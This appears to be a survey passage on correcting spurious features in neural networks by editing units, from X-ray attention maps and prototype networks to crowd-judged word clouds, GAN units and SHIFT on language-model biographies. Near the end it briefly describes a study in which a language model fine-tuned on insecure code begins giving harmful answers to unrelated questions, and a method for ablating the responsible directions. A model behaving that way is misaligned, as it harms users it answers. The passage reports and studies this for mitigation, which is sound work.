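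People can also mark faults one image at a time. In *Embedding Human Knowledge into Deep Neural Network via Attention Map*, Mitsuhara, Fukui and colleagues (2019) used a network that produces an attention map, a 14 × 14 grid of numbers that determines how much each region of the image affects the answer. A person can redraw the map with a mouse, for example to move the highlighted area from a football to the Dalmatian next to it.

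They first edited the attention maps of 1,000 images that the network had misclassified, without retraining it. This corrected 16.8% of the mistakes. Most of the answers stayed wrong even with the edited maps, so the network's attention was only part of the problem. The edits also didn't improve the network's answers on other images.

To make the corrections carry over, Mitsuhara and colleagues retrained the parts of the network that produce and use the map, adding a penalty to the usual loss:

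map penalty = γ × ‖edited map − network's map‖

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty. For ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, 43 people edited 30,917 maps from the 100 categories on which the network did worst. All this editing reduced the error rate on those categories only slightly, from 31.16% to 30.88%.

The method did better on photographs of the retina, where doctors had already outlined the signs of disease. Mitsuhara and colleagues turned these outlines into attention maps, and the accuracy of their best network rose from 97.22% to 99.17%. The dataset has only 201 images, so the improvement amounts to about four more correct diagnoses. They also didn't compare this improvement with the effect of the same amount of extra training on unedited maps.

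Marking concepts takes far less human effort than marking pixels in each image, because one judgement that a coloured square is irrelevant applies to every image that contains it. In a test with artificial squares, the ProtoPDebug method received one example of each square and performed as well as a network trained on clean images. An earlier method did not, even with pixel-by-pixel markings for every training image.

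### Getting the effect without the retraining

Retraining can be slow, and an expert who has to wait for a developer to do it may give up after one round. Some methods estimate the result of retraining instead. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's weights would change if some of its training data were removed or altered. In a test where researchers corrupted 10% of the concept labels, this method achieved more than 99% of the improvement from full retraining. The estimate may be less reliable for a fault like the chest drain, because a spurious feature is a consistent pattern and the errors in the test were random.

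*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) presents Proto-RSet, a tool that lets people edit prototype networks in seconds. It freezes everything before the final layer and works out in advance which sets of final-layer weights fit the training data almost as well as the best set. When a user removes a prototype, the tool looks for a set that gives that prototype zero weight. It estimates the loss much as Optimal Brain Damage does, but keeps the interactions between weights that Le Cun and colleagues dropped.

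Suppose two similar prototypes each have a weight of 1 and a curvature of 1, with an interaction of 0.9, and the tool allows the loss to rise by at most 0.2:

| Edit | New weights | Rise in loss | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the first, leave the second alone | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | No |
| Delete the first, adjust the second | 0 and 1.9 | 0.095 | Yes |
| Delete both | 0 and 0 | 1.9 | No |

Donnelly and colleagues saw the same thing in a real model, where removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another.

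For a user study, they added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species and asked laypeople to remove the prototypes that focused on the squares. They rejected the work of 20 of the 51 people who finished, mostly to screen out those who had missed nearly all the faults or removed too many unaffected prototypes. The other 31 removed 80.8 prototypes on average, although the researchers had counted only 27 clear cases among 1,509. Some of the rest may have overlapped a square only partly. Donnelly and colleagues then applied each person's choices using four methods:

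| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion alone | About 0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Deletion, then retraining the final layer | 8.4 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |

Proto-RSet was much faster than ProtoPDebug and far more consistent. Retraining the final layer took a few minutes longer than Proto-RSet and gave almost the same accuracy, but the "removed" prototypes could keep some weight because training only penalised their use.

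None of the methods reliably improved accuracy, even though the photographs used to measure it had no squares. Like last-layer retraining, Proto-RSet can only reweight features already in the frozen layers. Proto-RSet also kept accuracy steady when the researchers removed up to 100 prototypes at random, so stable accuracy isn't evidence that the users chose well.

In another test, on skin cancer images, Donnelly and colleagues picked out ten prototypes that ignored the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Proto-RSet removed nine of them, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. For the tenth, it reported that no set of weights without that prototype would fit the training data well enough. When the researchers removed that prototype anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

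Such a warning could prevent a bad edit, but, like a pruning score, it can't distinguish a medically useful part from a spurious one. If almost every collapsed lung in those data appeared with a drain, the tool might also label the drain prototype indispensable.

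## Whether people can tell which units to remove

Whether people edit a model directly, mark its faults or change its data, someone usually has to work out what a unit responds to and then judge whether the model should use it. For example, a unit in a model that diagnoses collapsed lungs might respond to chest drains. A lay person might recognise the tube in a row of X-rays as easily as a radiologist does, but not know that doctors insert it after diagnosing a collapsed lung, which makes it a bad reason for the diagnosis. Most experiments test both steps at once, so a poor result can come from a misleading picture of the unit, a lack of knowledge or both.

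### Lay people and word clouds

In the FIND experiments, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had people with no special expertise decide which units to switch off, then measured the effect on the models. Each text classifier had 30 features, which responded to phrases of two, three or four words. A feature's value for a text was its strongest response to any phrase in that text. The researchers displayed each feature as a word cloud of the training phrases that activated it, with larger type for phrases that activated it more strongly. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

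Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged each cloud. In the two experiments that tried to repair a model, the procedure was:

1. The workers chose the class that the cloud fitted, or said that it could be either.
2. The researchers compared the majority answer with the class that the feature supported in the final layer.
3. If the two differed, they switched the feature off with a mask.
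4. They retrained the final layer on the original data, with the mask in place and the earlier layers frozen.

They did this for three networks with different starting weights and averaged the results.

An earlier feasibility study checked whether the workers' answers meant anything. The researchers trained classifiers on only 500 restaurant reviews or 100 product reviews, so that some features would be poor. They ranked the features by how well the workers' answers matched the way the model used them, then switched off ten at a time. The table shows macro F1, a version of F1 that gives every class equal weight:

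| Features switched off | Restaurant reviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Ten rated best | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Ten in the middle | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Ten rated worst | 0.743 | 0.821 |

Each edit removed the same number of features, so the differences come from how the workers had rated the removed features. On both tasks, removing the best-rated features lowered scores the most. The small gain from removing the ten worst-rated features on restaurant reviews could be due to chance, since scores varied by about 0.04 between runs.

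The same test failed on a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions. Switching off its ten best-rated features lowered macro F1 on restaurant reviews only from 0.799 to 0.798, while switching off the middle ten lowered it to 0.785. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that their word clouds didn't show accurately what these features did. If so, workers could have judged the clouds well and still picked the wrong features.

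The second experiment tried to reduce gender bias in two classifiers. One decided whether a biography described a surgeon or a nurse, and the other decided whether a message was abusive. To measure bias, the researchers compared the error rates for texts that mention men and texts that mention women with the overall rate, then added the two absolute differences. If the false positive rate is 10% overall, 4% for men and 18% for women, the measured bias is 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14.

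| Classifier and judge | Features switched off | Macro F1 | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse, original | 0 | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0.338 |
| Surgeon or nurse, crowd | 11.3 | 0.934 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| Surgeon or nurse, one annotator | 12 | 0.933 | 0.118 | 0.085 |
| Abusive or not, original | 0 | 0.783 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Abusive or not, crowd | 12 | 0.770 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
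| Abusive or not, one annotator | 18 | 0.743 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

The crowd workers made the biography classifier much fairer but the abuse classifier less fair. The researchers had instructed them not to treat gender words as a clue to either class. But many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible", and the workers kept those features because of the abuse. Retraining may then have given those features more weight, although the researchers didn't test this.

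The single annotator used a blunter rule, switching off every feature whose main phrases contained a gender word. This reduced both gaps but lowered macro F1 on the abuse task by 0.04. A short program with a list of gender words could have applied the same rule, so the success depended little on human judgement of individual features.

The third experiment tested the two edited classifiers on shifted data. One had learned to distinguish posts about Christianity from those about atheism in the newsgroup collection with the telltale punctuation marks, and the other to distinguish positive from negative reviews of clothes, shoes and jewellery.

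| Training data | Test data | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Newsgroup posts | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Newsgroup posts | Web pages about religion | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Clothing reviews | Clothing reviews | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Clothing reviews | Music reviews | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Clothing reviews | Mixed product reviews | 0.793 | 0.797 |

On the newsgroup task, the workers' votes switched off 14.3 of the 30 features on average. Many of the words the original model had linked to atheism were names of frequent posters, such as Keith and Schneider, which were useless on other websites. The edited model scored 0.025 lower than the original on newsgroup posts but 0.068 higher on the web pages, so a developer who tested it only on newsgroup posts might have rejected it.

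The clothing model had fewer obvious faults. People voted to switch off six of its features, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in positive reviews. The gains elsewhere were tiny.

The newsgroup result is the best evidence in FIND that lay people can repair a model, but it lacks a random-edit control. Switching off half the features at random and retraining the final layer might also have weakened the names' influence, though the feasibility study suggests it probably wouldn't have worked as well. The task also suited lay judges, since anyone can tell that the name Keith isn't evidence of atheism, and there were only 30 features to judge. BERT-base, a language model from 2018, has 768 before its final layer, so getting ten answers for each would take 7,680 judgements. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that people judge attention heads instead.

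### Flaws that anyone can see

The clearest case of people picking the right units comes from image generation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images by training against a second network that classifies images as real or generated. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied GANs that generate scenes such as living rooms and churches. Some of the images had obvious flaws. For each of the 512 units in one layer, the researchers looked at the ten images out of 1,000 that activated it most, and noted the units whose images looked wrong. They typically found 20 faulty units in ten minutes, then set those units to zero.

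They measured the result with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs; lower scores are better. They also asked online workers whether the edited image looked more realistic than the original.

| Units set to zero | FID | Preferred the edited image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | |
| 20 at random | 43.17 | 49.9% |
| 20 chosen by eye | 27.14 | 72.4% |
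| 20 chosen by an automatic score | 27.6 | |
| All 30 chosen by either method | 26.1 | |

*On the Units of GANs*, a shorter account of the work, gives different figures. The FID fell from 52.87 to 32.11, and 79.0% of viewers preferred the edited images. The improvement is similar in proportion, and removing units at random again had almost no effect.

The random-edit control makes this much stronger evidence than the newsgroup result. But the size of the improvement is partly due to the choice of test images. Bau and colleagues calculated the FID on 10,000 images that strongly activated the chosen units, which had the most to repair, so a typical image would probably improve less.

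An algorithm also chose units almost as well as people did. It scored each unit by calculating the FID of the 10,000 images, out of 200,000, that activated the unit most. The 20 units with the worst scores included 10 of the 20 that people had picked, while chance would give an overlap of less than one. *GAN Dissection* reports nearly identical results from removing either set, even though half the units differed. Agreement between judges can therefore be a poor guide to how well their edits work.

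Later researchers trained a classifier to identify faulty units automatically. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021), human raters judged that this approach fully corrected about half of 500 flawed images and improved 86% to 96% of them, depending on the dataset.

Automation works well here because real photographs show what a generated image should look like. The problem is harder to detect when a classifier treats a chest drain as evidence of disease, because the X-ray itself looks normal. An image quality score can't detect this, and neither can a person who doesn't know why the drain is there.

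### Whether a clear meaning makes a unit important

An expert will find it easiest to judge units that respond to one recognisable thing. It would be convenient if these were also the units that mattered most, but early tests suggested otherwise. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) scored units by their class selectivity, which measures how strongly a unit prefers one class:

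selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Here m₁ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and m₂ is its average activation for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for ambulances and 1 for everything else scores 2/4 = 0.5, and one that responds only to ambulances scores 1.

The researchers then ablated units one at a time. In a network that read digits, the correlation between selectivity and the damage from removal was only 0.095. In a network that classified small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less, mainly because of a pattern in the early layers. The researchers concluded that studying highly selective units could be misleading. But they had measured preferences for whole classes, and they acknowledged that units for features such as textures or object parts, which would include a chest drain detector, might behave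 differently.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that measuring average accuracy had missed much of the damage from removing units. In a network that classified 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

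Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how removing it affected overall accuracy, but a good predictor of the largest drop in accuracy for any one class. Experts usually object to how a model handles particular cases, so the class results matter more to them.

Ablating single units has another weakness, which is that a unit can look unimportant because others share its job. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this by changing how networks train:

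total loss = usual loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalizes selective units, so training produces fewer of them. In one network this raised accuracy by over 2%. In another, Leavitt and Morcos cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. They also checked that the selectivity hadn't just moved from single units to simple combinations of units.

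So a network can classify images well without units that have an obvious class preference. If the same is true of other features, a radiologist who looks through every unit and finds no drain detector can't conclude that the network ignores drains. The German intensive care team removed 10 of its model's 85 curves because it couldn't interpret them. Doing the same with units in a deep network would be risky, because a unit that people find confusing may still be useful. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warns more generally against focusing on single neurons because of their intuitive appeal.

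### Explanations that mislead

People almost always judge a unit by a few images that activate it, a word cloud or a heat map, and each of these can mislead. Between five and nine people described each of the 512 units in one layer of a GAN that generates living rooms, based on the images that activated that unit most. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. One of these units seemed to respond to sofas, but an automatic check of 1,000 images found that it responded mostly to ceilings, which were rare among the 20 images people had seen. Removing it to get rid of sofas would mostly have changed ceilings.

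The type of picture also affects people's choices. In *SPADE* (2023), people used an artificial picture of what activates a neuron to find the part of a real image that activated it. When they made a choice, it agreed with an automatic method 73.6% of the time with ordinary pictures and 79.9% with pictures made after the researchers simplified the network.

*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) describes a harder task. People saw pictures of five features that a classifier used to recognise one unnamed type of object, then chose the image that best matched them. When the features came from a standard final layer, which gives some weight to every feature, people's choices were close to random. Sparse autoencoder features may be easier to judge, since crowdworkers in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which introduced SHIFT, rated randomly chosen ones 52.8 out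 of 100 for interpretability and random neurons 32.6. But a feature that seems easy to understand can still mislead, as the "sofa" unit did.

Faults that nobody has thought of are probably the hardest to find. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, with a spurious feature (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) planted in one class of each. To check whether a model relied on the feature, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class where it had been planted. They called a model faulty if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did for any of the three features.

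They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some participants knew about the possible spurious features and others didn't. They saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation:

- a heat map of the pixels that influenced the prediction
- a score for how much the prediction depended on a named concept
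- the training images that had influenced the prediction most

None of the explanations helped people who hadn't heard about the spurious features. Among those who had, only the concept scores helped, and only when the feature was easy to see. Separate measurements showed that heat maps can also highlight a hospital tag in a model that doesn't rely on it, so a radiologist who trusted such a map could try to correct a fault that didn't exist.

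*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It proposes a way to compare kinds of explanation when the spurious feature is unknown, and argues that some may be effective.

These explanations also covered individual predictions. A person who reviews every unit doesn't need to suspect a fault in advance, because they will eventually reach the drain detector. The FIND workers caught features full of people's names without anyone warning them about names. The German doctors likewise noticed the change in blood-clotting tests while going through all 85 curves. A full review may therefore catch faults that explanations of single predictions miss, as long as the model is small enough to review and the fault has its own recognisable unit.

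### Whether the judge must be human

People can't inspect everything in larger models, and one solution is to reuse their judgements across models. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes SpuFix, a method in which people label directions in one image classifier's activations as spurious or valid. An algorithm then finds directions in other classifiers that respond to the same images, and prunes those that match a spurious direction. This partly answers the objection that a hand edit repairs only one model, although a poor match could remove something useful from another.

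Language models can also inspect units. An agent called MAIA, built on a model that handles images and text, runs its own experiments on a unit before describing it. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), using MAIA to describe 100 neurons cost about $65 for one image classifier and $116 for another, with roughly 10 neurons in the first and 20 in the second needing another attempt. At those prices, describing the 512 GAN units that people looked through in ten minutes would have cost about $330 to $590. Newer models may be cheaper, but *AnyBottle* (2026) still calls MAIA impractical for a sparse autoencoder with thousands of features, and affordable only after a selection step has reduced them to a handful.

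Looking at each feature once takes much less effort. With CBDebug, feedback from an older language model already gave results similar to those from the students' feedback. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, tested a newer language model on chest drains.

Their training set had 1,152 X-rays, half showing a collapsed lung with a drain and half showing neither, so the drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The procedure had five steps:

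1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on the outputs of an existing chest X-ray network.
2. They kept the 120 features that best separated collapsed lungs from the rest.
3. For each feature, Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, received five X-rays with the active areas highlighted and gave a score from 0 to 10 for how spurious the feature was.
4. They used the features that scored 8 or more to sort 600 X-rays, and worked out which directions in the network's activations separated the X-rays with strong suspicious features from those with weak ones.
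5. They trained a new final layer with a penalty for depending on those directions.

So they didn't switch any features off. The language model marked the fault and training corrected it, as in CBDebug.

Fel and colleagues gave the model two sets of instructions. In the first, they told it that every collapsed lung in the training data came with a drain, and asked it to choose features that represented tubes and similar devices. In the second, they didn't mention drains and asked for features that represented anything other than evidence of a collapsed lung. The model chose 24 features under the first set and 38 under the second. The two selections had 18 features in common, compared with about 8 expected by chance. Even without being told about drains, the model identified them, along with heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders.

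Ordinary training on the confounded data gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, and training on balanced data gave 56.0%. Several versions that used the language model's choices matched or exceeded that second figure. But each test group contained only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. Random guessing would be right about half the time in every group, so even 56.0% is weak for a medical classifier.

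To check the choices, Fel and colleagues compared the eight directions built from them with a single direction calculated from drain labels. The eight captured about 98% of its length, whereas eight random directions would have captured about 10%. However, the labels came from software that detects drains. Radiologists didn't score the same 120 features, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the language model agrees with an expert.

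Some of the success may have had other causes. The 600 X-rays in step 4 included equal numbers for each combination of diagnosis and drain, and assembling such a set requires drain labels. The researchers also needed those labels to choose their settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. And since drains predicted the diagnosis perfectly in the training data, many of the 120 features were probably related to drains before the language model saw them. A random choice of 24 might have done fairly well, but the comparison doesn't appear to include one.

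The chest drain is also among the best-known shortcuts in medical AI, so a language model's training text may describe it many times. Finding it is different from noticing a fault that no one has described. On the other hand, the participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study failed to notice even a planted fault when nobody had warned them about it.

### Comparing judges on the same units

No published study seems to have asked experts, lay people and language models to judge the same units and compared all three with random choice. Separate studies can't provide this comparison, because they used different models, pictures and questions. A useful comparison would start with a model containing planted faults, confirmed by the method Adebayo and colleagues used. All the judges would see the same pictures of the same units, and half of each group would get a warning about the type of fault.

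Suppose 10 of 120 units carry the fault and each judge may remove 24. Random choice would find 2 of the 10 on average, so a judge who found 8 would clearly beat chance, but one who found 3 might be lucky. The researchers would then need to apply each judge's choices in the same way, with the same retraining, and measure worst-group accuracy on shifted data, because different choices can work equally well, as two lists that shared only half their units did in the GAN experiment.

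The planted faults should include some that take expertise to recognise. Anyone can tell that a stripe, a copyright tag or a person's name is irrelevant, so experiments that use only these can't show what a radiologist adds. Asthma in the pneumonia data would be a much better test, because a lay person or a language model might reasonably take it for a valid medical input. If experts did better only on faults like that one, hospitals could have a cheaper reviewer screen thousands of units first and ask doctors only about those whose meaning depends on how patients were treated.

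## Whether expert edits beat simpler fixes in language models

Expert editing wastes time if a simpler fix works just as well, even if the expert picks exactly the right units. Text is a good place to test this because developers can delete suspicious words before training. The best-known attempt to show that hand edits are worth the effort is SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). A person looks through the sparse autoencoder features that a text classifier relies on and switches off those that shouldn't matter. The researchers posted the method in 2024 and published it in 2025.

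### Nurses and professors

In the test described in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a classifier had to read a short biography and decide whether it was about a nurse or a professor. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender alone gave the right answer. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female nurses and professors.

Most of the automatic remedies don't work on training data like these. Last-layer retraining and GroupDRO need at least a few examples of male nurses and female professors, and the training set had none. Relabelling wouldn't help either, because every label was already correct. Nothing in the data showed that gender shouldn't count, so a person had to decide that.

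The researchers used Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters. They averaged its activations over all the words in a biography and trained a linear classifier on the result, leaving the language model itself frozen. Then they followed four steps:

1. They estimated how much each autoencoder feature affected the classifier's error on the training data, and kept the 67 features whose effect passed a threshold.
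2. They looked at the texts that activated each of the 67 most strongly, and at the words whose probability changed most without it.
3. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the person's profession and set them to zero.
4. As an option, they retrained the linear classifier on the same biased data, with the 55 features still switched off.

The first step needs a shortcut, because the autoencoders had more than 600,000 features between them and testing each one separately would take far too long. If m is the classifier's error on a biography and a is a feature's activation, the effect of switching the feature off is approximately

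effect ≈ (0 − a) × average slope of m between 0 and a

The researchers calculated the slope at ten points between 0 and a. Suppose a is 2 and the classifier already assigns its answer a high probability, so the slope there is only −0.1, while the average slope between 0 and 2 is −0.6. If a is reduced to 0, the slope at 2 predicts a rise in error of 0.2, while the average slope predicts 1.2. A method that used only the local slope could therefore miss a feature that the classifier depends on heavily.

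Many of the 67 features were easy to judge. One responded to words about women in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so the researchers removed it. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". The strongest features for this task were rated 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 52.8 for random features and 36.0 for the strongest neurons.

All figures below are percentages on the balanced test data. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answers would be right if they were guesses about gender, so 50% means it ignores gender.

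| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept scores | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

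The concept-score baseline is a concept bottleneck model. The researchers listed 20 words related to the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and measured how closely each biography's activations resembled those of each word. They then trained a classifier on the 20 scores. This method also uses human knowledge, but writing 20 words takes much less effort than judging 67 features.

For the selection with balanced labels, an algorithm used the gender labels to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. This selection matched SHIFT's profession accuracy, but its accuracy on the worst group was 13 points lower. The researchers took the match as evidence that their own judgements were highly informative. However, both selections came from the same 67 features, so they must have had at least 43 in common. Even a random choice of 55 would share about 45 with the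 researchers' choice, whose judgement amounted to choosing which 12 features to keep. *Sparse Feature Circuits* doesn't report a random-edit control that kept 12 features at random, which would have shown how much that judgement was worth.

The researchers also tried to apply SHIFT to neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when balanced labels guided the choice of neurons, removing 55 of them worked much less well than removing sparse autoencoder features, so SHIFT's results depended on the autoencoders.

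### Deleting the words instead

A critic reran parts of the experiment in 2025 and argued that the task was too easy to show that SHIFT was useful. Ten of the 55 features came from just after the embedding layer, which turns each word into numbers before the model has combined it with its neighbours. Features there can do little more than detect particular words. Switching off only those ten gave almost the same result as SHIFT:

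| Fix | Profession accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 features off | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| Only the 10 embedding features off | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Only the other 45 features off | 84 | 58.5 |
| Gendered words deleted before training | 93.7 | 89.2 |

For the last row, the critic deleted pronouns, possessives and titles such as "Mr" from the biased biographies and trained a new classifier on the edited text. It did slightly better than SHIFT with retraining, and nobody had to inspect any features. The critic also tried another language model, skipping all the layers after the embedding. Deleting the words still gave 92.7%, while a classifier trained on balanced data in the same way reached 89%.

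The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the 93.7% came from a classifier that read the language model's first layer, a different layer from SHIFT's. When the critic used the same layer as SHIFT, word deletion gave only 86.5%, well below the 93.1% that SHIFT reached with retraining. Developers are free to use whichever layer works best, but with only the biased data they would have had no easy way to identify it.

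Samuel Marks, the first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, agreed with the critic's main point. In his view, an experiment like this can separately test whether a method works as intended and whether it beats simpler ones. SHIFT could have failed the first test if switching off the features had left enough information about gender for the classifier to relearn the same bias, but that didn't happen. The word-deletion result refuted any claim that SHIFT beat simpler methods.

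Marks warned that if SHIFT succeeded on the biographies only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, it might also fail on harder tasks where deleting words would fail. Imagining such tasks is therefore a shaky way to defend SHIFT, though Marks expected people to be tempted by it. Switching off only the 45 later features improved the classifier, which is some evidence that SHIFT can do more than delete words, but Marks called the evidence for this very weak.

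Expert editing may still have one advantage over deleting gendered words, which people can do only if they already suspect gender is a problem. Reviewing all of a classifier's features can reveal a fault no one suspected, as it did in the FIND experiments. The experiment on biographies didn't test this advantage, because the researchers who judged the features had put the gender pattern into the data themselves.

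### Larger language models

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the biography test with two larger models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have roughly two and nine billion parameters. They also introduced a faster way to shortlist features, called CircuitLasso. It predicts the label from the autoencoder features at a single layer by minimising

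prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

The penalty pushes most weights to zero, and a person then inspects the features with the largest remaining weights. As in SHIFT, the researchers themselves picked out the features related to gender.

Each cell gives profession accuracy and then worst-group accuracy, in per cent:

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
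| Original classifier | 61.9 / 24.4 | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
| Concept scores | 83.3 / 67.7 | 90.1 / 86.8 | 94.7 / 91.5 |
| Classifier on a few autoencoder features | 84.0 / 70.0 | 90.5 / 87.5 | 95.0 / 91.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 76.0 | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 / 89.0 | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso, then retraining | 94.2 / 88.7 | 95.1 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 91.5 |

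Without retraining, SHIFT did far worse than the concept scores on both larger models. It does seem to have removed the right features, since gender accuracy fell to about 52% on each model. The problem was probably in the classifier's remaining weights, as in the toy X-ray network after masking, and retraining fixed it in both cases.

With retraining, SHIFT's lead over the concept scores shrank as the models grew. In worst-group accuracy, it was 21.3 points ahead on the smallest model and 5.6 points ahead on Gemma-2-2B, but 1.2 points behind on Gemma-2-9B. Three models and one dataset are too few to establish a trend. Still, the simplest explanation is that larger models represent "hospital" and "tenure" well enough for a list of 20 words to be enough. Yin and colleagues didn't include word deletion in the comparison, and it might have done just as well.

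A better autoencoder can also make up for the lack of retraining. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) tested SHIFT with an autoencoder specialised for rare concepts. Before retraining, worst-group accuracy was 76.0% with an ordinary autoencoder and 88.5% with the specialised one. After retraining, the difference was half a point, 89.0% against 89.5%. Retraining a linear classifier takes little compute, so few developers would train a special autoencoder just to avoid it.

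Yin and colleagues' method, CircuitLasso, cut the computing time for the largest model from 1,056 seconds with SHIFT to 125, but neither figure includes the time people spent interpreting features. At a minute per feature, a person would need more than an hour to interpret the 71 features SHIFT selected for that model. CircuitLasso selected 59, which would save about 12 minutes of human time, less than the 15 minutes of computing time it saved.

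### Taking the person out

Other researchers turned SHIFT into an automatic test of sparse autoencoders in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), using a language model as the judge. An algorithm selected the 50 features most connected with the unwanted attribute, and the language model removed any it couldn't interpret as related to that attribute. Scores before and after this filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the judge made little difference to which autoencoders scored highest.

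Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, dropped the judge altogether. Their version, called Spurious Correlation Removal, trains a biased classifier, switches off a fixed number of features that an algorithm connects with the unwanted attribute, and measures how much of the damage this repairs:

score = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

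By this formula, the original SHIFT experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 before retraining. The automatic version requires labels for the unwanted attribute, which SHIFT was designed to work without.

The test mainly compares autoencoders with each other, so it can't show whether editing features beats deleting words. Karvonen and colleagues report that simpler baselines beat sparse autoencoders on several of SAEBench's tasks. They also found that, for most types of autoencoder, removing a fixed number of features repaired less of the bias as the autoencoder grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. They suspect larger autoencoders split a concept into many narrower features. If so, someone editing by hand would have to find and remove more of them to get the same effect.

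*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an audit by one of SAEBench's developers, found that the score is unreliable. Chanin tested it on artificial data whose true features were known. When ten features were removed, a perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones, and when 50 or more were removed, better autoencoders tended to score worse. On real language models, the score sometimes fell as an autoencoder received more training. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the score. The audit undermines most of the evidence that the automatic version of SHIFT might have provided, but it doesn't show that SHIFT fails when a person chooses the features.

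Chanin also points to studies in which simple methods did better on related tasks. Logistic regression on a language model's activations beat classifiers built on autoencoder features, even when training data were scarce or mislabelled, or when the test data differed from the training data. In another comparison, prompting steered a model better than changing its features did. To be worth the effort, a hand edit now has to beat both word deletion and baselines like these.

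### A fault that no word list covers

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, worked on a harder problem. A language model trained further on code with hidden security flaws can start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. No list of words would catch this, because the training examples contain only code. Correcting the labels would mean replacing the insecure code, which the model is supposed to learn to write in this experiment.

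The researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent unwanted concepts, and judged them by the texts that activated them. They then removed those directions throughout the additional training. If h is the list of activations and v is an unwanted direction of length 1, the model continues with

h′ = h − (h · v)v

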